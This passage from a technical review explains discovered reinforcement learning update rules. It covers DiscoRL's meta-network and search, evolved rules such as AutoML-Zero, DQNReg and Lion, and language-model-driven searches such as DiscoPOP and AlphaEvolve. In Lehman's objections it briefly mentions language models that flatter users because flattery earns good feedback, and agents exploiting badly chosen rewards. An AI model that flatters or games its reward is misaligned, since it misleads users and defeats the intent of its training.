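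Suppose the middle square already has its correct value of 0.9 and the top square is still at 0. With a step size of 1, temporal-difference learning raises the top square to 0.81 and leaves the middle square unchanged. Suppose the agent instead reduces half the squared error, ½(0.9 × V(middle) − V(top))², by following its slope downward in both values. The top square still rises to 0.81, but the middle square falls from 0.9 to 0.17, because the update also pulls its correct value toward the top square's incorrect one.

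Programmers usually solve this by having the software treat the target as a constant when it calculates the slope. In doing so, they decide which predictions are used to train which others. In DiscoRL, the agent always treats the targets as constants, and the search determines how the meta-network builds them. A target-based rule can also imitate a loss by placing each target a small step down that loss's slope, so using targets doesn't rule out the updates a loss would produce.

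### A memory that lasts the agent's whole life

LPG's LSTM reset its memory between episodes, so its only information about whether an agent was new or experienced came from the agent's outputs. DiscoRL adds a second LSTM, with 128 units, that carries its memory from one update to the next throughout the agent's training. This memory can reflect slow changes, such as those in the usual size of the rewards or the agent's progress, and the rule can adjust its targets accordingly.

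Luo tested what this memory contributes in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball. He multiplied all the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. With the memory intact, agents reached at least 80% of the way from random to perfect play at every factor. When he reset the memory to zero after each update, they reached this level only at factors of 1 and above. The memory therefore helps the rule work with very small rewards, at least in this game. On a simplified version of Breakout, agents handled all five reward scales he tried, with or without the resets.

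### Backpropagation through 20 updates

The meta-gradient again combines the effect of the rule on the agent's parameters with the effect of those parameters on the agent's performance. As with LPG, the team estimated the second effect with an actor-critic method, whose value function was not part of the finished rule. For the first, they backpropagated through 20 agent updates, compared with five for LPG. Twenty updates are a small part of an agent's lifetime, which in DiscoRL was 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. The search therefore still favours rules that bring quick progress, though less strongly than it would with a shorter window.

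Longer windows take a lot of compute and memory because the calculation needs a gradient of a gradient. Each update follows the gradient of the agent's loss, so differentiating through the update involves second derivatives. These form the Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For an agent with 10 million parameters, the Hessian would have 100 trillion entries, so software computes only its product with a vector. The standard method works backwards through a calculation that already includes a backward pass, and it has to store the intermediate results of the forward and backward passes.

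Five members of the DiscoRL team found a cheaper way. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, used the fact that the Hessian H is symmetric, so that multiplying it by v from the left gives the same numbers as multiplying from the right. The product from the right has a simple meaning:

$$Hv=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

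The Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Software can compute it alongside the gradient, without storing the inner backward pass. In a representative test, the method reduced active memory by up to 95% and running time by 25%. The amount of computation still grows in proportion to the number of updates in the window.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) list other savings on the project's website. They used gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. They also made every part of the search deterministic so that they could resume it exactly after a hardware failure.

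### Keeping the search stable

The search for Disco57 trained 128 agents in parallel, and the search for Disco103 trained 206. Each agent had its own environment, and all the agents in a search used the same meta-network.

The size of the meta-gradient varies widely between games. If one game produces a meta-gradient of 100 and another produces 0.1, the first determines almost all of their average. DiscoRL therefore passes each agent's meta-gradient separately through Adam, an optimiser that divides a gradient by its typical recent size, and averages the resulting steps. When Gaspard repeated the procedure, he also limited the length of each agent's meta-gradient to 1 before applying Adam. LPG had needed a bandit to choose separate learning rates for its 15 environments, whereas DiscoRL makes the adjustment in the outer loop.

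Two extra terms restrain the search. One rewards high entropy in the learned predictions, as in the search for LPG. The other penalises policy targets far from the agent's recent policy, because a large jump can ruin an agent that had been learning well. The team also replaced agents at the end of their lifetimes with new, untrained ones, so the rule had to train agents from scratch as well as improve agents that already played well.

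### Results on seen and unseen environments

After each search, the team froze the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch. The table lists the environments held out for each rule.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 video games | Used in discovery; IQM of 13.86 | Used in discovery; similar to Disco57 |
| ProcGen, 16 games with randomly generated levels | Held out; beat the published methods in the comparison | Used in discovery; better than Disco57 |
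| DMLab-30, 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds | Held out | Used in discovery; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game with tools and resources | Held out; competitive | Held out; human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game displayed as text | Held out; third on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | Held out; better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, box-pushing puzzles | Held out | Held out; close to MuZero, the best method |

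An IQM of 13.86 means that, averaged over the middle half of the results, the agents' margin over random play was almost 14 times the human player's. Training was also faster than with MuZero, which uses computation to look ahead before each move.

The ProcGen result is a better test of whether the rule is general, because the search that produced Disco57 used no ProcGen games. Agents trained with Disco57 still beat those trained with human-designed methods, including PPO and MuZero. LPG, by contrast, had transferred from toy grids to Atari but usually lost to A2C there.

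In NetHack, agents earn points by exploring a dungeon that changes with every game. The leading entries in the 2021 challenge used knowledge of the game to define subtasks or add intermediate rewards. The DiscoRL agent did neither and ranked third on the challenge's leaderboard. That ranking is weak evidence about the update rule, because the leaderboard was four years old and hardware and networks also affect the score. The team therefore trained an IMPALA agent in the same setting, and it did much worse, which is better evidence that the rule was responsible.

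Disco103 outperformed Disco57 on every benchmark except Atari, but its gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 do not show that it generalises better, because the search that produced it used those environments. Only Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were new to both rules. Disco103 did better on all three, which fits the team's view that more varied environments produce a more general rule. However, the search for Disco103 also used more agents and twice as many processors, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from variety.

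The team ran two to five seeds per environment. The Atari and ProcGen averages cover many games, but the Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban results each depend on a few runs, so small differences there are uncertain. The seeds also vary only the agents trained with the finished rule, so they don't show how good a rule another discovery run would produce. Gaspard, who also completed a single discovery run, notes the same limitation in his own result.

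### What "state of the art" means here

Disco57 set its Atari record on the same 57 games that the outer loop had used to tune the rule, although the test agents were new. The meta-network had no access to the screen, so it could not memorise a maze or an enemy's route, but it could still adapt to features that Atari games share, such as how often rewards arrive, how long games last and how quickly good agents learn.

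Human-designed rules have a similar advantage, because researchers have used Atari to choose between algorithms since DQN appeared, and have kept the ideas that raised scores. Rainbow, a well-known successor to DQN, adds six extensions to it: double Q-learning, prioritised replay, a dueling network, multi-step learning, distributional learning and noisy networks. Many of these became established through results on Atari.

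The outer loop could fit its rule to Atari more closely than a researcher could, though, because it could adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers using feedback from all 57 games, while a researcher who studies Atari scores can change a few terms in a formula or a few hyperparameters. The Atari record therefore shows that automated search can produce a better rule for a known set of games than years of human work had. That is a substantial result, but the held-out benchmarks are a better basis for claims about a general algorithm.

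The choice of average also affects the record. Because the IQM ignores the lowest quarter of the scores, an agent could fail completely on the ten hardest Atari games without lowering its IQM, if those games were already among its worst results. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, focus on ten hard games that require difficult exploration or involve long delays between a decision and its reward. Their human-designed agent, Wayfarer, learns reusable skills such as crossing a room or descending a ladder. They claim it is the state of the art on these games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. This claim and DeepMind's can both be true, because they concern different kinds of agents and different ways of scoring Atari.

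### What happens when parts are removed

The team repeated the discovery process with individual parts changed and tested the resulting rules on Atari. These ablations help separate the contribution of the search from that of the human-designed parts.

In one variant, small grid worlds replaced the Atari games as training environments. The resulting rule did much worse on Atari, although the meta-network and search method were the same. LPG's modest Atari scores may therefore have been largely due to its toy environments. The result also makes it less likely that a set of simple tasks that take little compute could yield a strong general rule. It does not show that Atari is especially suitable for discovery, because the rule trained on Atari had the advantage of being tested on the same games.

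Performance also fell without the learned predictions y and z. The agent still had a policy, a value function and a learned target for the policy, so the drop indicates that y and z supply something useful beyond these. Using smaller agents during discovery also gave a weaker rule, but Oh and colleagues report that the finished rules work for agents with far more parameters and training data than those used to discover them.

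DiscoRL performed much worse without its value function q. It is therefore only partly a discovered algorithm, because q learns from Retrace, and people designed both Retrace and the idea of a value function. This result is compatible with the LPG experiments, in which a version with an ordinary value function, LPG-V, did worse than the version with learned predictions. LPG-V used the value function in place of learned predictions, while DiscoRL uses both. Together, the experiments suggest that learned predictions are useful and that, at DiscoRL's scale, they work best alongside a conventional value function.

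There are two possible reasons why q matters so much. Values may be so useful that any good rule needs them, in which case giving them to the agent only saves the search from rediscovering them. Or the search may be unable to rediscover them well, because a window of 20 updates gives only a weak signal about predictions whose benefits come much later. LPG did learn value-like predictions, but in far simpler environments. The ablation does not show which explanation is right. Better searches could eventually do without Retrace if the first is right, but would need a longer window or another method if the second is.

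### What the learned predictions contain

DiscoRL is a black-box rule, so nobody can read its predictions from a formula. The team studied them by watching how they changed during play, testing what information they held, and altering them to see what happened.

Some predictions spiked shortly before important events, such as a large reward. The team then compared how well different outputs of the agent could forecast upcoming events in the game. The learned predictions were better than the policy and value function at forecasting large rewards and the future entropy of the policy. For example, an agent in a maze may have only one sensible move now (low entropy) but face a difficult choice at the next junction (high entropy). A value function can assign the same value to this position and to one with no choices ahead, but a forecast of entropy would distinguish them.

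The predictions also depended on different parts of the screen from those that mattered most to the policy and the value function, which makes it less likely that y and z are just value functions. LPG's learned predictions did resemble values, but DiscoRL's agents already had q, so a second copy of the values would have been of little use.

To test whether the rule uses the information found in the predictions, the team altered the predictions for later time steps and measured the effect on the targets for earlier ones. The targets changed substantially, so DiscoRL does bootstrap, although nobody had programmed it to do so for y and z. The design did make this easy to discover, because the meta-network reads those later predictions before it produces the earlier targets.

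It remains unclear how predicting that a difficult choice is coming helps the rule. A human researcher who proposed predicting future entropy would normally explain why it should help, and others could try the idea in a different algorithm. DiscoRL provides a clue to a useful idea, but people still have to work out why it helps.

### Lehman's three objections

Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher at Lila Sciences and the University of Oxford, wrote a commentary on the work for *Nature*, "AI that develops its own algorithms" (2025). He was impressed by the transfer to unfamiliar tasks and thought humans would probably not design future reinforcement learning algorithms. But he did not think DiscoRL was close to removing people from AI design, and noted that its creators had not claimed this.

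His first objection is that people designed the search space. He considered this space DiscoRL's main conceptual advance, because it is large enough to contain new algorithms and smooth enough to search with gradients. However, truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning lie outside it, and only human insight could expand the space.

The results largely support him. Between LPG and DiscoRL, people added the action-dependent predictions, the value function and the second LSTM, and removing the value function alone seriously hurt performance. The search found new contents for y and z, but people had decided that the agent should make such predictions and learn by matching targets. People also chose the environments. Gaspard tried to automate part of that choice by generating games from random neural networks, with a far smaller budget than DeepMind's. His rule improved on its untrained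 starting point in all 26 games he tested, but DQN beat it in most of them. The objection is weaker when applied to everyday research, because human researchers also spend most of their time improving algorithms within an accepted framework, and DiscoRL has shown it can do that.

Lehman's second objection is that a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises whatever reward people specify, but specifying a good one for a complex real task is an unsolved problem. His example is language models that flatter users because flattery earns good feedback.

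The DiscoRL results don't count against this. All the benchmarks are games or game-like tasks that come with a reward, and the outer loop used the same rewards to judge the rule. The NetHack agent did well without hand-made intermediate rewards, which suggests that a better rule can reduce one part of the work of designing rewards. Luo's experiment in Catch showed that the rule can handle rewards in very different units. In both cases the reward still measured what people wanted. The same objection applies to PPO and every other human-designed rule in the comparison, so it limits what automating the update rule can achieve but is no reason to prefer the human rules. If anything, a more effective rule makes a badly chosen reward more dangerous, because agents become better at exploiting it.

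The third objection is to the search method. Meta-gradients improve a rule in small steps, each of which has to raise measured performance. Lehman thought this was unlikely to produce the boundless innovation of a research community, which explores many different ideas at once.

Starting from a random network, DiscoRL's small gradient steps led to bootstrapping, to predictions that no one had specified and to a record on Atari. But a researcher can keep a rule that performs worse now because it might lead to a better one, and a gradient-based search cannot. Disco57 reached its best reported form after about 600 million steps per game, and the next improvement came after people had supplied more environments and more hardware. Oh and colleagues expect performance to keep rising with both. Two rules are too few to tell whether it will, or whether progress will depend on people redesigning the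 search space again. Lehman suggested that evolutionary algorithms and language models that write code could explore more widely, and thought that opinion in the field favoured the language models.

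## Searching for algorithms written as formulas or code

Evolutionary algorithms and language models that write code, the alternatives Lehman suggested, usually produce symbolic rules. These are formulas or short programs that people can read, shorten and copy into other software, unlike the 754,778 numbers of DiscoRL's meta-network. Meta-gradients are of little use for finding such rules because programs, like architectures, change in discrete steps. An evolutionary search instead keeps a collection of programs, makes random changes to the better ones and tests the results. More recent searches use a language model to suggest the changes.

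### Evolution from empty programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve complete machine-learning algorithms from scratch. Each candidate program had three parts: Setup filled a small memory, Predict read an example and gave an answer, and Learn used the correct answer to update the memory. Each part was a list of instructions, such as multiplying a stored matrix by a stored number. Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

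The search began with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it picked about ten programs at random, copied the best one, mutated the copy and added it to the population, then removed the oldest program. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, change one of an instruction's arguments, or rewrite a whole part of the program at random. Even a good program was removed once it became the oldest, so its code survived only through descendants that also scored well. This limited how long one lucky score could skew the search.

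Even for a trivial task, good programs can be as rare as one in 10¹² random candidates, so the search had to test candidates extremely fast. Real and colleagues used proxy evaluation on tiny images compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. They also ran each new program for a few steps and compared its predictions with those of earlier programs. If the predictions matched, the search reused the old score, which made it four times faster. Dropping weak candidates partway through their tests made it another five times faster. One processor core could then process 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and the searches typically ran on 100 to 1,000 cores for five days.

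Starting from empty programs, evolutionary search discovered a two-layer neural network and the gradient descent to train it. Later programs beat such a network on image tasks, using techniques such as normalising the gradient and averaging the weights over time. When training data was scarce, the evolved programs added noise in a way that resembles dropout, a standard method for keeping a network from memorising its training data. People had already invented these techniques, and a two-layer network is a weak baseline, so the experiment showed that evolution could rediscover human ideas on small problems but did not yet show that it could improve on the best of them.

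### An evolved loss for Q-learning

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of evolution to the loss that trains a DQN-style agent. They wrote each loss as a graph. Some nodes hold inputs, such as the reward and the discount factor. Others apply a neural network or perform an operation such as addition or taking a maximum. The last node outputs the loss. A mutation replaces a node with a random operation on random inputs. Each node's output has a type, such as a number, a state or an action, so the search can rule out combinations that make no sense.

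Testing a loss means training an agent, which takes far longer than testing an AutoML-Zero program. Two checks avoided most of this work. About 70% of the proposed losses gave the same outputs as an earlier one, so the search reused its score. The search first tested the rest by training an agent on CartPole, a simple game of balancing a pole on a cart. About 40% of them failed, so fewer than a fifth of the proposals needed the full test. The search ran on 300 processors for about three days and evaluated around 20,000 programs.

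When the search started from random graphs and used two environments, CartPole and a lunar lander, it rediscovered DQN's temporal-difference loss. With CartPole alone, it found a less general version without the discount factor, because CartPole did not require discounting.

A warm start from DQN raised the final training score by 40% and led to a new loss, DQNReg:

$$L=\delta^2+0.1\,Q(s,a),\qquad \delta=Q(s,a)-\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{targ}}(s',a')\big]$$

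Here Q_targ is an older copy of the agent's network. The first term is DQN's usual squared error, which is lowest when Q equals its target. The second term moves the minimum to δ = −0.05, so each value settles 0.05 below its target. In the three-square corridor with γ = 0.9, the values of moving down become 0.95, 0.805 and about 0.67, instead of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. DQN tends to overestimate values because taking the maximum tends to select actions whose estimates are too high. Human researchers had already found that reducing this overestimation helps, and DQNReg reduces it by adding one term to the loss.

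The term also has a drawback, because the shortfall accumulates with distance from the reward. In a corridor of 13 squares, the value of walking down from the top falls to −0.09, while leaving by the top exit, which gives no reward, has a value of −0.05. An agent that learned these values exactly would take the top exit. The constant 0.1 therefore suits some combinations of reward size, discount factor and distance better than others, and Co-Reyes and colleagues suggested tuning it for each environment.

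DQNReg matched or beat DQN and double DQN, a human-designed correction for overestimation, on almost all the simple control and grid tasks. It also transferred to Atari, although the search had used no games with images:

| Game | DQNReg | PPO | Double DQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 35,466 | 44,127 | 39,544 |
| Asteroids | 2,390.4 | 2,097.5 | 734.7 | 1,364.5 |
| Boxing | 100.0 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 88.0 |
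| Bowling | 80.5 | 40.1 | 68.1 | 50.4 |

These are only four games, and the comparison scores come from earlier papers instead of new runs under the same conditions. On Asteroids, DQNReg's normalised score is still only about 0.04. DQNReg has not replaced DQN as a starting point for searches either. *RLDiscover*, a search from October 2026, again began from DQN.

### Lion, an evolved optimiser

An optimiser turns the gradient of a loss into a change to the network's weights. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started an evolutionary search from AdamW. The best of 2 million random programs was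 much worse than AdamW, so searching without a good starting point would have been difficult.

Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs and recognised about 89% of them as duplicates, leaving 20,000 to 30,000 to test. The evolved programs were full of instructions with no effect on the result. Chen and colleagues kept these during the search because a useless line could become useful after another mutation. Once they had removed the redundant lines, the core of the best program was this:

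$$a=0.101\,g+0.899\,v,\qquad u=\frac{a}{|a|},\qquad v\leftarrow 1.109\,a-0.109\,g$$

Here g is the gradient, v is the program's memory and u is the update. The second formula is a roundabout way of taking the sign of a, since any number divided by its own size is +1 or −1. Substituting the first formula into the third gives v ← 0.997v + 0.003g, an ordinary running average. Chen and colleagues dropped some remaining transformations of the gradient, adjusted the constants and named the result Lion:

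$$u=\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m+0.1\,g),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(u+\lambda w),\qquad m\leftarrow 0.99\,m+0.01\,g$$

In this version, m is the running average, w a weight, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. If m is 1 and the new gradient is −5, the sum is 0.4 and the weight keeps moving in the old direction. With a gradient of −10, the sum is −0.1 and the weight reverses direction. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. Lion stores one average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves 4 gigabytes of memory for a network of a billion weights at 32-bit precision.

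The search scored programs on small models that one chip could train in 20 minutes, while the intended tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. In many searches, the score on the small models eventually kept rising while the score on larger ones fell. This happened after about 15% of one run and about 90% of another. Searches in which it happened later tended to find programs that generalised better. Chen and colleagues therefore retested promising programs on a series of larger tasks before choosing one. The whole process used the equivalent of about 3,000 days of computation on a single TPU v2 chip.

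Lion raised the accuracy of vision transformers on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, by up to 2%, and cut the computation needed to pre-train them on another image collection to as little as a fifth. On language modelling, it performed similarly to Adam or better. The difference from AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets, and Lion's advantage shrank when each update used fewer than 64 examples. Lion also needs a smaller learning rate and stronger weight decay than AdamW, so a fair comparison requires tuning both optimisers.

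Google has used Lion in the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The review *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the sign function can cause convergence problems in some models. Near a minimum, where gradients are tiny, Lion still moves every weight by the full η and can step back and forth across the best value. A variant called RLion replaces the sign with a smooth curve. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a separate evolutionary search also produced sign-based updates, but kept some of Adam's scaling. This is some evidence that the sign is useful, though the optimisers in that search were evaluated on training runs of only 500 steps.

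### Reading a formula off a trained network

In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues trained a neural network to compute one part of PPO, then studied the network and wrote a formula that did roughly the same thing.

The part they replaced is the drift function, which penalises large changes to the policy. If ρ is the new probability of a move divided by the old one, and A is the move's advantage, PPO's drift is

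$$D=\max\big(0,\;[\rho-\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)]\,A\big)$$

where clip limits ρ to the given range. Take ε = 0.2 and a good move with A = 2. Raising its probability by half gives ρ = 1.5 and a gain of ρA = 3, but the drift is (1.5 − 1.2) × 2 = 0.6. The net gain is 2.4, the same as at ρ = 1.2, so the agent has no reason to raise the probability by more than 20% in one update.

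In LPO (learned policy optimisation), a small network computes D from seven combinations of ρ and A. All seven are zero when ρ = 1 and the network adds no constants, so an unchanged policy always has zero drift. The output also can't be negative. These properties place LPO within mirror learning, a theoretical framework that gives guarantees for a class of algorithms including PPO. The search could choose the shape of the penalty within those limits.

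Lu and colleagues turned the trained network into a formula by hand and called it discovered policy optimisation, or DPO (not to be confused with direct preference optimisation). Because the drift depends on only two quantities, ρ and A, a single plot can show the whole function. No one could plot LPG's LSTM this way, because its output depends on 20 steps of play and on the agent's predictions.

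### Language models propose the changes

Most random mutations produce duplicates or algorithms that fail, as the earlier searches show. A language model has been trained on text about existing algorithms, so it can make more sensible proposals. DiscoPOP, a 2024 system, used a language model to find loss functions for preference optimisation, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The model receives the code and scores of earlier candidates and writes the next one. According to Goldie and colleagues, searches that use language models usually test tens of algorithms instead of thousands.

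Goldie and colleagues adapted DiscoPOP to several parts of reinforcement learning, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the language model. They published the start of one conversation about the drift function, in which PPO's own drift scored 0.970. The model first proposed a penalty that grows with the square of log ρ beyond the threshold ε, but the code crashed. The corrected version scored 0.975, and the next two ideas scored 0.941 and 0.630. The corrected version, which was the second attempt, remained the best function the search found for making Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, walk. It was only 0.6% better than PPO in that test.

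The best function for MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, shows why readable code is useful. With x = (log ρ)/ε, it is

$$D=\max\Big(0,\;A\Big[\frac{x^2}{2}-\log\Big(1+\frac{x^2}{2}\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

The bracket is never negative, so D is zero whenever the advantage A is negative. Unlike PPO, the function therefore does not limit how far one update can lower the probability of a bad move. A researcher can see this difference in the formula and test whether it matters, but it would be much harder to notice in a black-box rule.

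### A direct comparison of the methods

To find out which kind of search works best, Goldie and colleagues compared five methods:

- Black-box learning trains a neural network to act as the rule. They used meta-gradients for LPG and evolution strategies for the others.
- Same-size distillation trains a second network of the same size to imitate the first.
- Smaller distillation does this with layers half as wide.
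- Symbolic distillation evolves a formula that imitates the first network.
- In language-model proposal, o3-mini writes and revises the rule as code.

They applied these methods to LPO, LPG and learned optimisers. One optimiser, No Features, receives only a parameter, its gradient and several running averages of the gradient. The other, OPEN, also receives information about training progress, the depth of the layer and whether a neuron has become inactive. They tested OPEN with and without a memory.

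The study ran the search once on Ant and once on four MinAtar games, except for LPG and the version of OPEN with a memory. It then tested the rules on a collection that also included other simulated robots, CartPole and a version of Crafter. For LPG, it used grid worlds for the search and MinAtar for the test. The memory version of OPEN was an optimiser from earlier work, trained on MinAtar.

| Learned part | Environments used in the search | Unseen environments |
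|---|---|---|
| LPO | Language-model proposals did worst | Language-model proposals did best |
| No Features optimiser | Language-model proposals did best | Language-model proposals did best |
| OPEN without memory | Language-model proposals and symbolic distillation failed | Both failed again |
| OPEN with memory | Black-box rule performed well but overfitted | Language-model proposal beat the black-box rule |
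| LPG | Not reported | Both kinds of distillation raised the average |

In the LPO experiments, the black-box network could adapt its drift to Ant or MinAtar in detail, while the language model stayed close to PPO, which people had designed for a wide range of tasks. As a result, the language model's functions gained less on the training tasks but lost less on new ones. Its optimiser for the memory version of OPEN was also very similar to Adam. Some of the good transfer therefore comes from the human-designed starting point.

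The optimisers that the language model wrote had another advantage. They took as input a learning rate that Goldie and colleagues had already tuned for each environment, including the test environments, using SGD (plain gradient descent) or Adam. The SGD rates ranged from 0.00025 on CartPole to 1.17 on the miniature Space Invaders, a factor of nearly 5,000. The black-box optimisers had to set their step sizes without this help. Goldie and colleagues point out that this tuning amounts to using a few trials in the test environment, so the optimiser results overstate how well the language model's code transfers by itself.

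OPEN without a memory was too difficult for o3-mini. It has 20 inputs, and many of the model's proposals produced errors even though the prompt explained each input and gave its shape and range. When the model wrote the version with a memory, its best optimiser ignored most of the extra inputs, and later attempts to use more of them performed much worse. The language model also needs an existing algorithm to start from. Goldie and colleagues found no suitable human-designed algorithm that used free-form predictions as LPG does, so they left the language model out of that comparison.

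Symbolic distillation did badly on anything complicated. The formula it found for OPEN on Ant reduces to an update of about −0.0004 plus a little random noise. This update does not depend on the direction of the gradient, so it cannot train an agent. Goldie and colleagues did not attempt symbolic distillation for rules with a memory. LPG takes 19 numbers at each step, counting every entry in its prediction vectors, so a formula covering 20 steps would need 380 variables. These failures are evidence against the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that symbolic rules generalise better, at least for formulas found this way.

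Distilling a black-box rule into a network of the same size sometimes improved its transfer. This required no new games, because the second network learned from artificial inputs. Distillation rarely did harm except with the memory version of OPEN, which carries information through a whole training run. A run can last tens of thousands of steps, but Goldie and colleagues could feasibly distil from sequences of only 20 or 100. Distilling into smaller networks was riskier, although one did well with LPG.

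Goldie and colleagues recommend language models for rules with few, easily understood inputs, if there is a good algorithm to start from and the hyperparameters can be tuned. For rules with many inputs, they recommend black-box learning, even though it takes a lot of compute. They tested each finished rule with 16 seeds but, to limit compute, ran each search only once. Repeating the searches could therefore change how the methods rank.

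### AlphaEvolve and games with hidden information

OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, and later searches have used stronger models. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves a population of programs by having a language model rewrite them. At each step, AlphaEvolve chose a good program, prompted the model to improve it, and added the result to the population if it ran correctly.

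They looked for better ways to solve games such as poker, where players cannot see all the cards. A solution is a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone. Exploitability measures how far strategies are from a solution by averaging what each player could gain by switching to their best reply. One established method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), plays a game against itself many times. For every decision it records each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 6, 2 and −3, it plays them with probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The final strategy is an average over all the rounds, since the strategy may never settle from one round to the next.

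Li and colleagues let AlphaEvolve rewrite three functions that control how regrets accumulate, how they determine the next strategy, and how the strategies are averaged. The search started from CFR+, a human-designed version, and scored each program after 1,000 rounds on four small games. The best program, VAD-CFR, was compared with human-designed algorithms on 18 games, including the four training games. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 and was in the top three on the others.

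VAD-CFR was also complicated, so Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. The table shows their scores converted into ratios. A value of 10 means that exploitability became ten times as high, which is worse.

| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Average the strategies from the first round | 180,000 | 101 |
| Discount positive and negative regrets alike | 16,000 | 12 |
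| Do not anticipate the next regrets | 11 million | 8.0 |
| Do not enlarge new positive regrets | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Do not adjust to the volatility of regrets | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| Keep only the three most important parts (WOP-CFR) | 6.3 | 0.76 |

The volatility adjustment that gives VAD-CFR its name made a large difference on the training games but almost none on the test games. The simplified WOP-CFR was worse on the training games but better on the test games, so the parts that Li and colleagues removed had mostly fitted the program to the four training games. However, they had looked at test results when deciding which parts to keep, so the test games were not fully held out for WOP-CFR.

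VAD-CFR has three other parts. It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy, so early mistakes do not affect that average. It also forgets negative regrets quickly, so an action that did badly early on can soon be played again. At round 100, WOP-CFR's version multiplies negative regrets by 0.39 and positive regrets by 0.999. Finally, the algorithm acts on a forecast of the regrets. Human-designed versions of CFR already contained related ideas, and the search combined them and chose more extreme settings. The search scored algorithms on runs of 1,000 rounds, so the 500-round delay may suit that particular length, and a run stopped after 400 rounds would have no average strategy.

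The second search concerned PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which builds a population of strategies by repeatedly adding the best reply to a weighted mixture of the existing ones. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code that sets the weights and produced SHOR-PSRO, which ranked in the top three on all 18 games. Its core was again a form of regret matching. It also had two additions, a schedule that changed over time and a pull towards the single best strategy, but removing either one slightly improved results on unseen games. Li and colleagues built a simpler version, PM-PSRO, which did even better on those games.

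Li and colleagues conclude that the language model is most useful for proposing ideas, with people deciding what to keep. Each algorithm came from a single search, neither has a proof of convergence, and the games had fewer than 350,000 distinguishable decision situations. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinated changes across several interacting functions, which is more than o3-mini achieved with OPEN. The tasks are too different to show how much of this improvement came from the model and how much from AlphaEvolve's larger search or the simpler inputs.

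### Other searches in 2026

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) is relevant to the limits that Goldie and colleagues found. It describes update rules that evolved without a prescribed actor-critic or temporal-difference structure and were competitive across a varied set of environments. This suggests that a language model does not always need a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm as a template, though being competitive is a weaker result than beating the established rules.

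*RLDiscover* (2026) started from PPO, DQN and SAC, another widely used actor-critic algorithm. It changed several interacting parts of the code together and used most of its training compute on promising candidates. The evolved programs learned better than the originals and solved some tasks on which the originals had failed. Some also transferred between tasks. Separate searches produced similar mechanisms, including losses that adapt to large errors and value targets that change during training. This makes the mechanisms less likely to be accidents of a single run.

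Language models have also begun to search for the rules that train language models. After initial training on text, a model often goes through reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for its answers, for example for solving a problem correctly. A long answer may earn only one reward at the end, so the update rule must assign credit to its different parts. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) presents POISE, which proposes such rules, tests them and uses the evidence to choose what to try next. The results show that this search is feasible, and the paper derives principles for when the discovered mechanisms help with sparse rewards. People can try those principles in other algorithms without repeating the search.

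## Where discovered learning rules stop working

A learning rule that passes one held-out test can still fail the next. Such failures have four main causes:

- The search used too few training tasks, or tasks that were too simple.
- The new agents, or the length of their training, differ from those in the search.
- The new problem depends on information that the rule does not receive.
- The learning rate does not suit the rule.

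A discovered learning rule can fail for several reasons at once, and a low score alone is not enough to tell them apart. The inputs that people give a rule strongly affect how well it transfers.

### Why rules transfer better without observations

RL² uses the same recurrent network to learn and to act, and that network receives the agent's observations. If a search trains it only in three-square corridors with the reward at the bottom, it can score perfectly by always moving down, without learning anything from rewards. It will then fail in a corridor with the reward at the top. The outer loop scores only results in the training corridors, where a real learning procedure scores no higher than a memorised answer.

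LPG cannot store that answer because it receives the reward and the probability of the chosen move, but not the square or the direction of the move. It can learn something like "make a move more likely if a reward followed", which works in both corridors. Shuffling the names of the three squares and swapping the names of the two moves would not change LPG's updates to an agent that looks up its moves in a table. Training on one corridor is therefore equivalent to training on all 3! × 2 = 12 renamed versions of it. In an 11 × 11 grid, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to rename the squares. The equivalence is only approximate for agents with neural networks, because a network treats similar observations alike. A rule can still overfit to the information it receives, such as how often rewards arrive.

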